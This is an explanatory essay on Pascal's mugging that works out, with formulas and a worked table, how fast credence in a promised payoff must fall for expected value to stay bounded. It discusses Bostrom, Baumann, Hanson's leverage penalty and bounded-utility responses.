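# How fast credence must fall as a promised payoff grows, if expected value is to stay bounded

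## The mugger's offer and why it matters who speaks first

Pascal's mugging is a problem in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as the money in a person's wallet, and promises an enormous reward in return. The victim thinks the promise is almost certainly false. But if the victim weights the reward by its probability, as is usual, even a tiny chance of an enormous reward can be worth more than the money, and the stranger can make the promised reward as large as necessary. The problem is named after Pascal's wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes belief in God the better bet. The mugger promises only finite rewards, so doubts about infinity do not solve the problem.

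Most people feel sure that the victim should keep the wallet, but it is hard to explain why. A natural explanation is that bigger promises deserve less belief, and that if belief falls fast enough as the promise grows, no offer is worth much. How fast belief must fall is partly a mathematical question, and stating it exactly requires a few definitions.

### Credence, utility and expected value

A *credence* is how probable a person takes a claim to be, as a number from 0 to 1. *Utility*, measured in *utils*, is the value that the person tries to maximise. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs in utils, each multiplied by the person's credence that it will occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs a dollar to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If a dollar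 counts as one util, the possible winnings have an expected value of ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 utils. This is more than the price of 1 util, so someone who maximises expected value plays.

The usual argument for maximising expected value is that it pays in the long run. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an undated essay by the independent writer Gwern, bases this argument on the law of large numbers, by which average winnings settle near the expected value over enough trials. That is a good reason to play the coin game every day for a year, but a weaker reason to take a bet that wins once in ten quadrillion tries, since nobody lives long enough to make more than a tiny fraction of those tries. The mugging still assumes a victim who maximises expected value.

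The mugger promises a payoff of N utils and asks a price of c utils. p(N) is the victim's credence that the mugger will deliver N, given that he has promised N and the victim pays. The offer is worth N × p(N), and the victim pays if that exceeds c. In the coin game, N is 3, p(N) is ½ and c is 1. The coin lands heads half the time whether the prize is $3 or $3 million, but how much the victim should believe the mugger may well depend on how much he promises.

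### From a threat to a promise

Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in his 2007 blog post *Pascal's Mugging* and posed it as a threat. A stranger demands five dollars and says that otherwise he will use magic powers from outside our simulated world to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes, each the exponent of the one below, about 7.6 trillion layers tall. 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still, but it can be written with six symbols.

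Yudkowsky was troubled that a short description can pick out a gigantic number. He was thinking of a machine that gives lower credence to hypotheses that take longer to specify. Its penalty for length would do almost nothing to offset the stakes. He suggested a fraction written as a decimal point, then a string of zeros as long as the Bible, then a 1. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by that fraction still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. He would not have paid the five dollars, but he admitted that he could not satisfactorily explain why.

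A threat complicates the problem because someone might have a policy of refusing all blackmail, whatever the numbers. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, treats such a policy as enough to answer Yudkowsky's version, in which the mugger makes a threat. Nobody needs a policy against accepting gifts, so if the mugger makes a promise instead, the victim has to decide how far to believe him.

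*Pascal's mugging*, a three-page dialogue by Nick Bostrom (2009), made that change. The mugger has forgotten his gun and must talk Pascal into handing over a wallet that holds 10 livres. He offers to return the next day with double the money, then with ten times the money, and Pascal declines both offers. The mugger asks how likely he is to keep his promise. Pascal guesses 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents of the wallet, or 20,000 livres. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, that offer has an expected value of 20 livres, twice what Pascal would hand over.

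Pascal reasonably replies that he might give a 1 in 1,000 chance to getting 100 livres, but would rate the chance of 20,000 much lower because he doubts that the mugger has so much money. The offer stops being attractive once p(20,000) falls below 10/20,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is only half his credence in the 100 livres.

So the mugger changes his approach. He gets Pascal to agree that Pascal maximises expected utility, that he measures utility in happy days of life, that it has no upper limit, and that 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000. The mugger then claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, with the magical power to produce any finite amount of utility. Pascal's credence in these powers is one in a quadrillion (10¹⁵). The mugger asks how probable it is that he has the powers *and* will use them to deliver on any promise he might make that night, however extravagant.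 Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, which implies a 1 in 10 chance that the mugger would keep his promise if he had the powers.

The rest is multiplication. Ten livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, or 1 util, so c = 1. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth

10¹⁶ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 1 util,

which is exactly the price. The mugger, feeling generous, promises 1,000 quadrillion:

10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 utils.

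After subtracting the value of the wallet, the surplus is 99 utils. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics. He wonders aloud whether he is confused about infinite values, the mugger assures him that none are involved, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

If Pascal makes a mistake, he makes it before he multiplies his credence by the payoff. He let his credence depend on the size of the promise when the mugger offered livres, but when the offer was in happy days, he gave one credence for promises in general and kept it after hearing the particular promise.

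### Baumann's games

Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009), a reply in the same issue of *Analysis*, challenges this step with three games. In the Very Simple Game, two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, because the second player can win by adding one to the first player's number. In Still The Very Simple Game, the first player names n, the second names m, and the second player wins if m × 1/n is greater than 1. That condition holds whenever m is greater than n, so this is in effect the same game, and the second player can win it the same way.

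The last game, Looks Like A Tricky Game, is the mugging. You can keep something you own, worth 1 util, or exchange it for a probability p of getting something with utility m. Suppose you have to state p before you hear m. If p is 1/n, the offer is worth taking when m × 1/n is greater than 1, that is, when m is greater than n. This is the previous game again. Pascal named an n of 10 quadrillion. The mugger could have won with an m of 10 quadrillion and one, but he offered a hundred times more.

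Baumann objects that all this depends on Pascal fixing his credence before he knows what the promise is. He calls it "extremely implausible" that the credence could be independent of the promise. People trust a stranger's promise of $10 and a coffee more than a promise of $1,000 and a dinner, and they trust the promise less as it grows. Baumann adds in a footnote that Bostrom's Pascal recognized this when the mugger was still offering livres.

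*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* finds only a strong intuition here and tries to supply an argument. It argues that there are infinitely many sums the mugger might promise, each with some credence above zero. A credence in "any promise" would have to be the total of these credences, which could only be 1 or infinity. Since that is absurd, no such credence exists. This argument fails for two reasons. First, an infinite series of positive numbers can add up to any positive total (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ... is 1, and halving every term gives ½). Second, and more importantly, there is no reason to add these credences together. Pascal's credence that the mugger's next promise will come true is an *average* of p(N) over the promises the mugger might make, weighted by how likely he is to make each one.

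That average is sound before the mugger names a sum, but Pascal goes wrong if he uses it afterwards. Suppose he thinks the mugger equally likely to promise 100 livres or 20,000, and gives a credence of 1 in 1,000 to the smaller promise and 1 in 100,000 to the larger. The average is 0.000505, or about 1 in 2,000. Now the mugger promises 20,000. If Pascal multiplies by the average, he values the offer at 10.1 livres and hands over his wallet, which holds 10. If he uses his credence in the promise he has actually heard, he values the offer at 0.2 livres and keeps his wallet. A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point. Someone might put the chance that the mugger keeps any promise he makes at 1 in 10³⁰, but if he promises an easy card trick, the right figure is much nearer 0.8.

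The mugger's question can also be read, though, as asking whether he is someone who can produce anything and always keeps his word. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* uses this reading against Baumann, arguing that the same magic would supply every reward, so Pascal's credence should depend on whether the mugger has that magic and not on the amount promised. If Pascal kept some credence in that claim however large a promise he heard, it would act as a floor, a positive level below which p(N) never falls. Whether he should keep any is a hard question, but hearing the promise gives him new information, and he may revise his credence in response. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, which continues Bostrom's dialogue, Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan (2023) have their mugger grant that Pascal may reasonably lower his figure once he knows the reward, though the mugger still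 asks for a figure now.

Baumann is right that Pascal need not carry his first figure over into the final calculation. Pascal may therefore believe larger promises less, but this does not yet settle how much less.

### One number or a whole function

The outcome depends on whether the victim states his credence before or after the mugger names the reward. In Bostrom's version the victim first states a credence, q, and the mugger then picks the reward, N. The offer is worth q × N, so the mugger wins with any N greater than c/q, where c is the price he asks. If q is 10⁻¹⁶ and the price is 1 util, he needs to promise more than 10¹⁶ utils. If Pascal had said 10⁻¹⁰⁰, any promise above 10¹⁰⁰ utils would have worked. Only a q of exactly zero is safe, and Hiller and Hasan's mugger objects that nobody should give zero credence to something possible. Their Pascal anticipates the problem and declines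 to quote any odds until he has heard the reward.

The mugger has another proposal ready. Pascal seems willing to give odds for a particular reward, so let him give them all in advance: a function that assigns a credence to every number x of days of bliss that the mugger might promise. Pascal thinks for a moment and offers

p(x) = 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

A promise of one day then gets a credence of about one in a billion. A promise of 1,000 days gets one in two billion, which makes the offer worth half a millionth of a day. The promise of 1,000 quadrillion days that won the wallet in Bostrom's dialogue gets about 10⁻²⁴, which makes the offer worth about a millionth of a day. No value of x makes the offer worth more than that. If the wallet is worth a whole day, as it was to Bostrom's Pascal, no single promise on these terms is worth giving it up for.

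Pascal still speaks first, and the mugger still picks his number last, after seeing Pascal's function. But Pascal has now settled his response to every number the mugger could choose, so he is like a player in the Very Simple Game who may hand in the instruction "whatever you say, plus one" instead of a number. As long as he sticks to the function, he ends up with the same credence he would have had if he had waited to hear the promise. Speaking first is dangerous only when it forces him to give the same answer to every promise, as it does when he names the single number q, which is a constant function.

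Keeping p(N) secret would not help Pascal much either. Bostrom's mugger starts by offering double the money and raises his offer from there. A mugger who doesn't know p(N) can keep doing this until Pascal accepts, if there is any offer Pascal would accept.

The mugger may be able to make an offer worth accepting even if Pascal's credence falls towards zero as the promised payoff grows. Suppose Pascal gives a credence of one in a billion to a promise of 1 util, and his credence drops tenfold each time the promise grows a hundredfold. When the mugger promises 10²⁰ utils, Pascal's credence is 10⁻¹⁹, so the offer has an expected value of 10 utils, while the wallet is worth only 1. In general, if p(N) is Pascal's credence in a promise of N utils and c is the value of the wallet, the mugger needs only one N for which N × p(N) is greater than c, and he can choose any N he likes. He has no such N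 only if p(N) is at most c/N for every N.

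## How fast credence must fall for one offer

Suppose the victim fixes p(N) for every N before the mugger names the payoff and the price. The *ceiling* is the least upper bound of N × p(N), the value of an offer, over all the offers the mugger could make. In a single deal, the mugger can get any price below the ceiling by choosing a suitable N, because some offer is worth more than that price. He cannot get the ceiling or more, because no offer is worth more than the ceiling.

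Whether there is a ceiling at all depends on how fast p(N) falls.

### Three rates of fall

Credence falls *slower than proportionally* if N × p(N) has no upper limit. Then for any finite price c, there is some N at which the offer is worth more than c, and the victim pays. The mugger can therefore ask for the wallet, the house or everything the victim will ever own. Bostrom's Pascal, who has the same credence in every promise, is an extreme case.

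Under a *proportional penalty*, p(N) = a/N, and the offer is worth

N × a/N = a.

N cancels out, so the victim pays any price below a and refuses any price of a or more, however much the mugger promises. The rule can only apply when N is at least a, because a credence cannot be more than 1. A smaller promise is worth at most its face value, which is less than a, so the ceiling is still a. Nobody's credences will follow the formula exactly, but the value of an offer stays bounded if they are close to it. For example, if p(N) is always between half of a/N and twice a/N, the value is between a/2 and 2a.

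Credence falls *faster than proportionally* if N × p(N) goes to zero as N grows. Then for any price above zero, there is some size M beyond which every offer is worth less than the price, so the victim refuses it. M depends on the price, and a mugger who asks for less can promise more without being refused.

The definition doesn't limit the victim's credence in offers up to M. We know only that this credence is at most 1, so none of these offers is worth more than M. No offer of any size can then be worth more than the larger of M and c, which proves that there is a ceiling. But the ceiling could be very high, since M could be a trillion.

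*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* uses the same division, with the names sublinear, linear and superlinear. It concludes that linear and superlinear rules both resolve the mugging, because a victim who rejects a small mugging will also reject a large one. Under a superlinear rule, however, the victim may turn down a small promise and accept a larger one, because N × p(N) can rise over a wide range of N before it starts to fall.

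### The rules in numbers

Suppose the mugger asks for a wallet worth 1 util, as it was to Bostrom's Pascal, so that c = 1.

Start with p(N) = 10⁻⁶/√N. This is again a tenfold drop in credence for every hundredfold increase in the promise, now starting from one in a million. By the time the promise reaches 10¹² utils the victim's credence is down to 10⁻¹², but the offer is worth

10¹² × 10⁻¹² = 1 util,

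which is the price. Any larger promise wins the wallet. A promise of 10¹⁸ is worth 1,000 utils, so the mugger could ask for 999 wallets. A commenter on Yudkowsky's original post made the same point with a much larger number. Someone whose doubt leaves only a 1/√(3↑↑↑3) chance that the mugger is telling the truth still has far too little doubt, since the stakes are 3↑↑↑3 and the product is √(3↑↑↑3). Taking the square root only halves the exponent at the bottom of the tower of threes, which makes no practical difference.

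Credence can fall much faster than this and still not fall fast enough. Suppose p(N) = a ln N/N, for N of at least 3, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the proportional penalty with an extra factor of ln N, which grows so slowly that it is only about 41 when N is 10¹⁸. The offer is worth a × ln N, so the mugger gets the wallet once ln N is greater than 1/a. If a is 0.1, he needs to promise a little over 22,000 utils. If a is one in a million, he needs a number with more than 434,000 digits. He can name a large enough number by saying "ten to the power of a million", and that promise is worth 2.3 utils.

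A factor that grows more slowly than the logarithm doesn't keep expected value bounded either. Suppose an offer of N utils is worth a millionth of a util for each base-3 logarithm needed to bring N down to 1 or less. A googolplex is a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros, and five logarithms bring it below 1, so a promise of a googolplex utils is worth five millionths of a util. But 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s and takes one logarithm for each layer, so a promise of that many utils is worth about 7.6 million utils.

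Under a proportional penalty, the size of the constant a determines whether the victim hands over his wallet. With a = 0.1, he gives a promise of 10¹⁸ utils a credence of 10⁻¹⁹. Every offer is then worth a tenth of a util, so he keeps his wallet however much the mugger promises. With a = 1,000, he gives the same promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁵. This is only one in a quadrillion, and it still halves every time the promise doubles, but every offer of at least 1,000 utils is now worth 1,000 utils. He therefore hands over the wallet, and would give up as many as 999 wallets for such an offer.

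Finally, take a rule under which credence falls faster than proportionally:

p(N) = 10⁻⁶ / (1 + (N/10⁹)²).

For promises well below a billion utils, the bracket is close to 1 and credence stays near one in a million. For promises well above a billion, credence falls with the square of N, so doubling the promise divides it by four. To find the most valuable offer, let x be N/10⁹. The offer is then worth

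1,000x / (1 + x²).

Since (1 − x)² is never negative, 1 + x² is at least 2x, so the value is never more than 500. It reaches 500 when x is 1, which is a promise of a billion utils. The value is greater than 1 when x is between about 0.001 and 1,000, so the mugger gets the wallet with any promise between about 10⁶ and 10¹² utils. He fails with promises of 10⁵ and 10¹⁵ utils, which are worth a tenth and a thousandth of a util.

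The table gives the value of the offer in utils under each rule. The victim hands over the wallet wherever the value is greater than 1.

| Promise N | 10⁻⁶/√N | 0.1 ln N/N | 0.1/N | 1,000/N | 10⁻⁶/(1 + (N/10⁹)²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.001 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | just under 1 |
| 10⁹ | 0.03 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10¹² | 1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 1,000 | just under 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | 32 | 3.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
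| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.000001 |

The 500 in the last column comes from the billion in the formula, which sets how large a promise must be before credence starts to fall quickly, and not from how fast credence eventually falls. If we replace the billion with a quadrillion (10¹⁵), credence still eventually falls with the square of N, but the most valuable offer is worth 500 million utils, and the mugger gets the wallet with any promise between about 10⁶ and 10²⁴.

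### How the mugger finds his number

A mugger who doesn't know p(N) can keep raising his offer, as Bostrom's mugger did. If he is patient enough, not knowing p(N) puts him at very little disadvantage.

Suppose he promises 1 util, then 2, then 4, doubling each time. Suppose also that the victim never believes a larger promise more than a smaller one. Take any promise N, and let D be the largest number on the mugger's list that is no greater than N. Then N is less than 2D, and p(D) is at least p(N), so

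D × p(D) is more than half of N × p(N).

For any offer, then, some offer on the list is worth more than half as much. If there is no limit to what an offer can be worth, there is no limit for offers on the list either, and a mugger who keeps doubling the promised payoff will eventually get any price he has set. If there is a limit, he can get any price below half of it.

A mugger who starts at 1,000 utils and keeps doubling his offer wins the wallet after 40 doublings under the square-root rule. Under the rule that peaks at a billion, he wins it after 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Under this second rule, he can miss the wallet by raising his offer too quickly. If he jumps from 1,000 utils straight to 10 trillion, his offers are worth a thousandth and a tenth of a util, though an offer of a billion would have worked.

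The victim might reasonably trust the mugger less each time he raises his offer. If credence falls by a smaller factor than the promise grows, this only delays the mugger. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* claims that he will win even if the victim marks down all the deals he has already refused, because the mugger can make a bigger offer. Suppose that under the square-root rule each refusal also halves the victim's credence in the next offer. Doubling the promise no longer works, because it multiplies the expected value by √2 (about 1.4) while the refusal divides it by 2. But if the mugger starts at 1 util and multiplies his promise by a hundred each time, the expected value grows fivefold per round, and he wins on the ninth raise, with a promise of 10¹⁸ utils.

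The doubling argument assumed that larger promises never get more credence than smaller ones. Without this assumption, the victim is worse off, because p(N) can fall very fast for almost every N and still leave him exposed. Suppose his credence is 1/N² for most promises but 10⁻⁶/√N when N is a power of ten. A promise of 10¹⁴ utils is then worth 10 utils to him, while a promise of 10¹⁴ + 1 is worth almost nothing. A mugger who doubles his offer would never discover this weakness, but one who goes up through the powers of ten wins the wallet at 10¹³.

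Credence must fall fast enough along every sequence of growing promises, not just for typical large numbers, because the mugger needs only one sequence on which it falls too slowly. A credence that favours numbers with short descriptions may contain such a sequence. Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) relies on the same fact in a more general setting, where the victim weighs up every hypothesis that a computer program could express. To prove that expected utility fails to converge there, de Blanc only has to construct one sequence of hypotheses whose utility grows faster than their probabilities can shrink.

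### What sets the constant

Under a proportional penalty, the victim is safe if a is less than the price. Nobody has a direct opinion about a, but its value follows from how much the victim believes promises of moderate size.

Suppose that the proportional fall begins at a promise of M utils. From there on, p(N) is p(M) × M/N, which is a/N with

a = M × p(M).

The constant a is the credence in a moderate promise multiplied by the size of that promise. Suppose that a util is one life saved, and that the victim gives one chance in a million to a stranger's promise to save a billion lives. Then a is 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶, or 1,000 lives. If his credence falls in exact inverse proportion to the promise from there on, a promise to save a googolplex lives is also worth 1,000 lives to him. If the money in his wallet would save a thousandth of a life when given to a hospital, he should be willing to give up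 nearly a million such wallets, even though most people would think one in a million a fairly dismissive credence. For him to keep even one wallet, a must be no more than a thousandth of a life, so his credence in the promise of a billion lives must be no more than one in a trillion.

Where the fall begins also matters a great deal. A victim who applies the proportional penalty from the very first util is safe with a wallet worth 1 util, because p(1) is at most 1 and so a is at most 1. But most people's trust stays roughly level over small sums and starts to drop somewhere above them, rather than halving when a promise goes from one coin to two. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* suggests that the proportional fall might take over at the total wealth of the earth or at the point where promises reach the millions, but doesn't choose between them. The essay also calls it odd that someone should expect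 the same fixed amount from every possible deal.

The function that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal offers, 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), shows how much depends on this choice. It is the same as

10⁻⁹ × 1,000/(x + 1,000).

The ceiling of a millionth of a day is the starting credence, 10⁻⁹, multiplied by 1,000, which is roughly the number of days at which the proportional fall takes over. The ceiling therefore depends as much on the 1,000 as on the one in a billion, and Hiller and Hasan have Pascal choose the 1,000 without giving a reason. If 10 billion replaces both thousands in the second formula, Pascal still gives one day of bliss a chance of one in a billion, and his credence still ends up falling in proportion to the promise. But the ceiling is now 10 days, and he hands over a wallet worth one day for any promise above about 1.1 billion days.

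We can calculate a constant from Bostrom's dialogue in the same way. Pascal's 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing 100 livres, or 10 utils, makes a equal to 0.01. If his credence had fallen in proportion from there, he would have given the final promise of 10¹⁸ utils a credence of 10⁻²⁰. He instead gave it 10⁻¹⁶, which corresponds to a constant of 100, because his credence had fallen by a factor of only 10¹³ while the promise had grown by a factor of 10¹⁷. Adopting a proportional penalty at that point, starting from 10⁻¹⁶, would not have protected him, because he would still have valued every later offer at 100 utils.

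The economist Robin Hanson tried to derive the constant from something other than intuitions about muggers. *Pascal's Muggle* (Yudkowsky, 2013) presents his idea as a "leverage penalty", which lowers the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of people whose fate it would let one decide. The reason for the penalty is that very few people can decide the fate of a huge number of others. Yudkowsky counts someone as solely responsible for an event if the chain of causes runs through no more than ten people's decisions, so each event has at most ten such people. He also supposes that at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. A randomly chosen person then has a chance of at most 100/X of deciding the fate of X people.

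The upper limit of 100/X accounts only for the rarity of the position. On its own, it is a proportional penalty with a constant of 100 lives, which is far too high to justify keeping the wallet. The victim also doubts that the mugger runs the universe from outside, as he claims in Yudkowsky's story, and that he would keep his word if he did. These doubts multiply the constant by further small fractions. Yudkowsky also wants to keep a penalty for complicated hypotheses alongside the leverage penalty. The final constant depends on these other doubts, which the leverage argument does not supply.

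Evidence can also raise the constant a. Suppose the mugger does something that is L times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds that he is honest by L. As long as the resulting credence is still small, it is about L × a/N, so every offer is worth about L × a. If a is a thousandth of a life, a feat that a real wizard is a thousand times more likely to perform than an impostor raises the value of the offer to about one life. *Pascal's Muggle* concludes that, under a proportional penalty, how much attention the mugger deserves is proportional to the strength of his evidence and doesn't depend on how many lives he says he will save.

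A constant well above zero can be reasonable. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends proportional penalties and gives voting as an example of a long shot that is rightly still worth taking under them. In a close election with N voters, one vote has roughly a 1/N chance of changing the result, and the result matters to about N people. If each of them gains 1 util from the better outcome, the vote is worth about 1 util, whether the electorate is ten thousand or a hundred million. Someone who would lose a tenth of a util by walking to the polling station should therefore go.

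Voting has the same form as an offer with a = 1, but the effort it takes depends on the distance to the polling station, and nobody adjusts that to what the voter would be willing to bear. The mugger sets his own price, and if he knows that a is 1, he will ask for 0.99. A constant that leads to sensible decisions in cases like voting can therefore lead to large losses when the other party sets the price.

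### The Anti-Mugging Axiom

In the LessWrong discussion of Bostrom's dialogue, one commenter proposed a ceiling as a general principle for decision theory. This "Anti-Mugging Axiom" requires that, for every state of knowledge X, the product P(E|X) × U(E|X) has an upper limit over all events E, where P(E|X) is the probability of E given X and U(E|X) is its utility. The limit may differ between states of knowledge, so the axiom does not cap how much good one might discover one can do. The commenter later said that "principle" would be a better word than "axiom", since a sound decision theory should satisfy it as a theorem.

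As worded, the axiom allows even the square-root rule. Once the mugger has promised 10¹⁴ utils, the victim's knowledge includes that promise, and the possibility that the mugger delivers contributes 10 utils to the expected value. If he promises 10¹⁸ instead, the victim is in a different state of knowledge, and the possibility of delivery contributes 1,000. The contribution is finite for every promise, so each state of knowledge can have its own upper limit even though the limits grow without bound as the promise grows. The mugger determines which limit applies by choosing how much to promise.

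Another commenter noticed this and proposed a single limit for all states of knowledge that differ only in the number the mugger has promised, which is the same as requiring that N × p(N) has a ceiling. This excludes the square-root and logarithmic rules and allows the other three in the table. The first commenter was wary of imposing one limit on all states of knowledge. Some amount of good would then be so large that no evidence could ever convince us it was attainable, because a credence near 1 in a large enough N would take the product over the limit. The narrower requirement avoids this problem. Promising more cannot take the product over the limit, but evidence of another kind can still raise the limit.

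More than two years after the original comment, someone asked, "bounded by what?" If the limit is worth 20 happy years of life, a mugger can keep taking things from the victim until the victim is close to starving. If the limit is lower, the victim probably won't bother to save for retirement, because the axiom covers all events, including likely ones. For a pension that is nearly certain to provide 25 happy years, the payoff times its probability is nearly 25 years, which a limit of 20 would rule out. A ceiling on N × p(N) avoids this problem because p(N) is the victim's credence only in this mugger's promises. He can set a ceiling of one happy hour for muggers and still save for retirement. The objection about starving still applies, since with a = 1,000 the victim satisfies even the repaired axiom and gives up 999 utils for a promise.

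The first commenter answered with a stronger condition, that for any sequence of events whose utilities go to infinity, the products of probability and utility must go to zero. They also offered a "uniform" version, which they thought was stronger still. Under this version, for every number e above zero, there is a utility u such that every event with a utility above u has a product below e. The two conditions are equivalent. If the uniform version fails for some e, then above every utility there is an event whose product is at least e. These events include a sequence whose utilities go to infinity but whose products do not go to zero, so the original version fails too.

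Applied to the mugger's promises, the stronger condition requires credence to fall faster than proportionally as the payoff grows. Awkwardly, this excludes the table's proportional penalty with a = 0.1, under which the victim never gives up more than a tenth of a util for anything, but allows the rule that peaks at a billion, under which he will give up almost 500 utils.

The uniform version requires that some u exist for every e but, as the critic had seen, doesn't limit how large u may be. If K is 3↑↑↑↑3, one could set u at K²/e. The condition then applies to an event with utility K only when e is greater than K, and in that case it requires only that the product of the event's utility and probability be less than e. That is true anyway, because no probability is greater than 1. So the mugger could still succeed by promising K utils, even though the condition is satisfied.

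A condition on what happens as the promised payoff N goes to infinity does not limit the victim's credence in promises up to any given finite size, and the mugger only ever promises finite amounts. To keep a wallet worth 1 util, the victim needs a ceiling of 1 util or less on the offer's expected value. He can know that a ceiling exists, or that his credence eventually falls with the square of the promise, without knowing whether the ceiling is that low.

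## When value does not grow in step with the amount promised

So far N has counted utils, but muggers usually offer goods such as money, days of life or lives saved. Let N now be the amount offered, and let u(N) be the utils the victim would gain from it. The offer is worth u(N) × p(N), and the victim is safe from unlimited demands only if this product has an upper limit. If u(N) grows more slowly than N, p(N) can fall more slowly too.

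### Money, lives and a limit on value

The mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that the utility of money grows with its logarithm, so that each doubling of a fortune adds the same amount. If u(N) = ln N, then under the rule p(N) = a/ln N every large offer has an expected value of a. Between a promise of a million coins and one of 10¹⁸ coins, ln N rises from about 14 to 41, so credence only needs to drop to a third while the promise grows a trillionfold. The square-root rule, p(N) = 10⁻⁶/√N, let the mugger demand any price when the promise was N utils. With logarithmic utility the same rule is safe, because the most valuable offer, about 7 coins, is worth less than a millionth of a util.

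Credence must still fall as the promised amount grows. Bostrom's Pascal, who gave every promise a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, would value an offer of N coins at 1 util once ln N reached 10¹⁶, so he would still hand over his wallet for a promise of 10^(10¹⁶) coins.

Additional lives saved may not diminish in value as additional money does. For someone who thinks the billionth life saved matters as much as the first, u(N) = N, so credence must again fall at least in proportion to the promise.

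At the other extreme, u(N) may never exceed some limit B, however large N becomes. Credence then doesn't have to fall at all. If it stays at q for every promise, no offer is worth more than B × q. But an offer can come as close to that as the mugger likes, and B × q may be a lot. With B = 10⁹ and q = 10⁻⁶, it is 1,000 utils. Suppose, for example, that

u(N) = B × N/(N + B).

A promise of N = 10¹² is then worth 999 utils, and a promise of just over a million is enough to win a wallet worth 1 util. A victim with a credence of one in a million will keep the wallet, however much is promised, only if B is at most a million.

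The limit can be much higher if credence is lower. With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, Bostrom's Pascal would have kept his wallet for any limit B up to 10¹⁶ happy days, or about 27 trillion years. It is not obviously unreasonable to think that nothing could be better for one person than that. A limit is harder to accept when the mugger offers to save other people. If N in the formula above counts lives and B is a billion, the victim would rather save a billion lives for certain than take an even chance of saving a trillion, because the first option is worth 500 million utils and the second slightly less. Some people will find this sensibly cautious, and others will think it gives far too little weight to the other 999 billion people.

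### When the mugger promises utils

Having utility that is logarithmic in money does not protect a victim if the mugger stops offering money. Bostrom's mugger switched from offering livres to offering happy days, which were Pascal's utils. Ten times as many utils are ten times as good by definition, so u(N) = N again.

Suppose Pascal has logarithmic utility and his credence in a promise of N livres is 0.1/ln N. Every large offer of money is then worth a tenth of a util to him. To provide v utils in money, a mugger would have to pay eᵛ livres, and Pascal's credence in that promise is 0.1/v. If he gives the same credence to a direct promise of v utils, he has a proportional penalty with a = 0.1 and is still safe. But he doubted the promise of livres because he doubted that the mugger had that much money, and a magician who produces happiness directly doesn't need any. Pascal therefore needs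 a separate reason for his credence in promised utils to fall at least as fast as 1/v.

A limit on utility still works when the mugger promises utils. If nothing can be worth more than B utils to Pascal, a promise of 2B utils is impossible to keep, so he can give it a credence of zero without being dogmatic about what the mugger can do.

### No rate is safe for every utility function

Suppose p(N) is always positive and falls steadily towards zero, as fast as you like. Let u(N) = 1/p(N)². This is a legitimate utility function, since it rises as N rises, and the offer is worth

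u(N) × p(N) = 1/p(N),

which grows without limit. If p(N) goes to zero but jumps up and down on the way, let m(N) be the highest credence the victim gives to any promise of N or more, and use u(N) = 1/m(N)² instead. Since p(N) equals m(N) at infinitely many N, the offers at those points are worth 1/m(N), which again has no limit.

For example, if credence halves with every extra unit promised, then p(N) = 2⁻ᴺ, and the utility function 4ᴺ makes expected value grow without bound. A promise of 20 units gets a credence of about one in a million but has an expected value of about a million utils.

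Nobody's utility grows exponentially with coins, but N might count something else. If N is the number of zeros in the number of lives saved, then u(N) = 10ᴺ for someone who values every life equally. Halving credence for each zero leaves the offer with an expected value of 5ᴺ utils, and even a tenfold fall for each zero is only a proportional penalty, which keeps expected value constant. Whether credence falls fast enough therefore depends on what N measures and how much the victim values it.

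Conversely, every utility function without an upper limit is vulnerable to some set of credences. For each positive whole number k, some payoff is worth at least 2ᵏ utils, and we can assign it a credence of 2⁻ᵏ. These credences (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on) add up to 1, so they describe a single gamble that pays exactly one of the prizes. Each of the infinitely many prizes adds at least 1 util to the gamble's expected value, which is therefore infinite. A mugger who makes one promise at a time can use payoffs worth at least 4ᵏ utils. If the victim's credence in the kth promise is 2⁻ᵏ, that promise has an expected value of at least 2ᵏ utils.

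This construction goes back to a 1934 paper by Karl Menger. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ coins if that happens on toss n. Bernoulli had used logarithmic utility to explain why nobody would pay a fortune to play. *St. Petersburg, Menger and slippery infinities* describes Menger's "Super St. Petersburg" game, which changes the prize to e raised to the power 2ⁿ⁻¹. The first five prizes are about 3, 7, 55, 3,000 and 9 million coins. Their logarithms are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each prize, weighted by its probability, contributes half a util, and the expected utility is infinite even with logarithmic utility.

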